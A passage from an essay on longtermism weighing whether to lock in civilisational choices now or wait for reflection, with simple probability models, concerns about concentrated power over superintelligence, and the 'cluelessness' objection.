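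He thinks that even extinction, which seems like the clearest case of all, might not leave this part of the universe empty. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. That leaves only about a one in four chance that it would stay empty. These odds affect estimates of how much would be lost through extinction, but humans would still not get another chance to choose.

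All this is informed speculation about technology that doesn't exist. *Weak point in most important century lock in*, an essay that also takes the danger seriously, calls its author's earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives more detail, but nobody has tested whether an AGI would keep the same goals for a thousand years, or whether its makers would give it the goals they intended.

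A decision-maker can use a rough estimate. Suppose the civilisation in the model could sometimes notice a bad choice and correct it before it did much harm. If the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, waiting a century gives it a 0.49 chance of a good outcome. Acting now does better if the chance of correcting a mistake is above 27 per cent, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.27 is also 0.49. Anyone planning such a choice should therefore look for a version that people could undo. Settlers could lease a star system instead of owning it, if somebody could still enforce the lease at that distance. Parents could make choices about their children's health without choosing their opinions.

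### Who inherits the options

Waiting helps only if *q* is higher than *p*. If the people who decide in a hundred years are no wiser than the people who could decide now, the delay only adds a century of risk. They may also be less well-meaning. Some of the options are terrible, and a later generation will probably have more power to carry them out.

The model can include the risk that reflection leads to a terrible choice. Suppose a century of reflection still gives a 60 per cent chance of a good choice, but also some chance of a choice as bad as the good one is good, such as a permanent tyranny that tortures its opponents. At a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of the bad choice reaches about 23 per cent, assuming that acting now carries no such danger. If acting now could also lead to tyranny, the threshold is higher.

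Much therefore depends on who will hold power. Mathers noticed that the essay on viatopia doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth, though MacAskill has discussed the issue elsewhere. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that MacAskill strongly favours spreading power widely, although many people who worry about existential risk would prefer a few actors, or even one, to guide humanity through the dangerous period. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting. People who win absolute power also tend to be unusually cruel, and they no longer have equals who contradict them.

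For the same reason, he would prefer a coalition of democracies, rather than one country, to build superintelligence, since any one democracy might become authoritarian. If each of five members independently had a 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that a majority would do so would be about 6 per cent. But the chances aren't independent, because authoritarian movements spread across borders and a frightening event can affect several countries at once. A coalition is still safer than a single country, but by less than this calculation suggests.

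Someone who expects later generations to be morally worse than her own has a reason to entrench some protections now, such as a ban on torture. But nearly every generation includes people who think the young are morally worse, so she needs better evidence than her own dismay. Useful evidence would include whether people can still criticise their rulers without fear and whether those rulers ever lose power.

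### Consequences nobody has thought of

A more radical objection is that nobody can tell whether keeping options open makes the far future better or worse. A medieval European who wanted to help people a thousand years later might have paid for a crusade, without knowing that science would matter more than almost anything else he could support. People today may be equally unaware of what matters most about their own choices. Some critics of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are especially important, call this "determinative unawareness", meaning that nobody has considered the possibilities that would settle whether an action is good.

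Greaves and MacAskill reply that all decisions rest on incomplete information, and that a person can include a catch-all for whatever she has missed. The critics ask what value she should give it. She has some reason to expect more unknown harms than benefits, since new technologies have had unforeseen side effects, and some reason to expect the opposite, since she may notice harms more easily than benefits. She can't assume that the unknown harms and benefits cancel out, and she has no way to tell how to weigh these reasons against each other.

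In the model's terms, the critics deny that anyone can put a single number on *q*. Suppose the decision-maker can say only that it is between 0.2 and 0.7. At a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, waiting a century gives a chance of a good outcome between 0.16 and 0.57, while acting now gives 0.3. New evidence that raised the lower figure from 0.2 to 0.25 would still not settle the choice, because waiting is clearly better only if the lower figure is above 0.37.

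The critics dispute that ignorance is the best reason to wait. They think the argument that later generations can discover what this one has missed assumes what it needs to prove. In their view, more capable descendants would do more of everything, and whether that is good in the end depends on the same unknown considerations. Someone who can't tell whether these descendants' existence will make the universe better therefore also can't tell whether giving them more time and choice will.

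The objection is hard to refute if the aim is to do what is best for everyone who will ever exist. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offers up to $50,000 for a decisive criticism of it or a new solution as promising as the existing ones. One existing solution, "bracketing", sets aside the consequences a person is clueless about and compares the rest. But the critics ask for more certainty about the comparison than people usually have when they act. Peace and open argument have helped people notice many kinds of mistakes, including some nobody had foreseen. This is some evidence that they would help again, though that evidence weakens the further ahead one looks and the less the future resembles the past.

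Even if the objection succeeds, it gives nobody a reason to hurry, because someone who cannot tell whether waiting is better for the far future cannot tell whether acting now is better either. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, denies that the argument makes everything people do meaningless, because its conclusion concerns only impartial altruism. People can still have reasons to care for those around them, keep their promises and avoid harms they can foresee. For example, an assembly deciding who should own the stars could reasonably refuse to let one company take them all because of how that would affect people over the next hundred years, even if it had no opinion about the effects over the next billion years.
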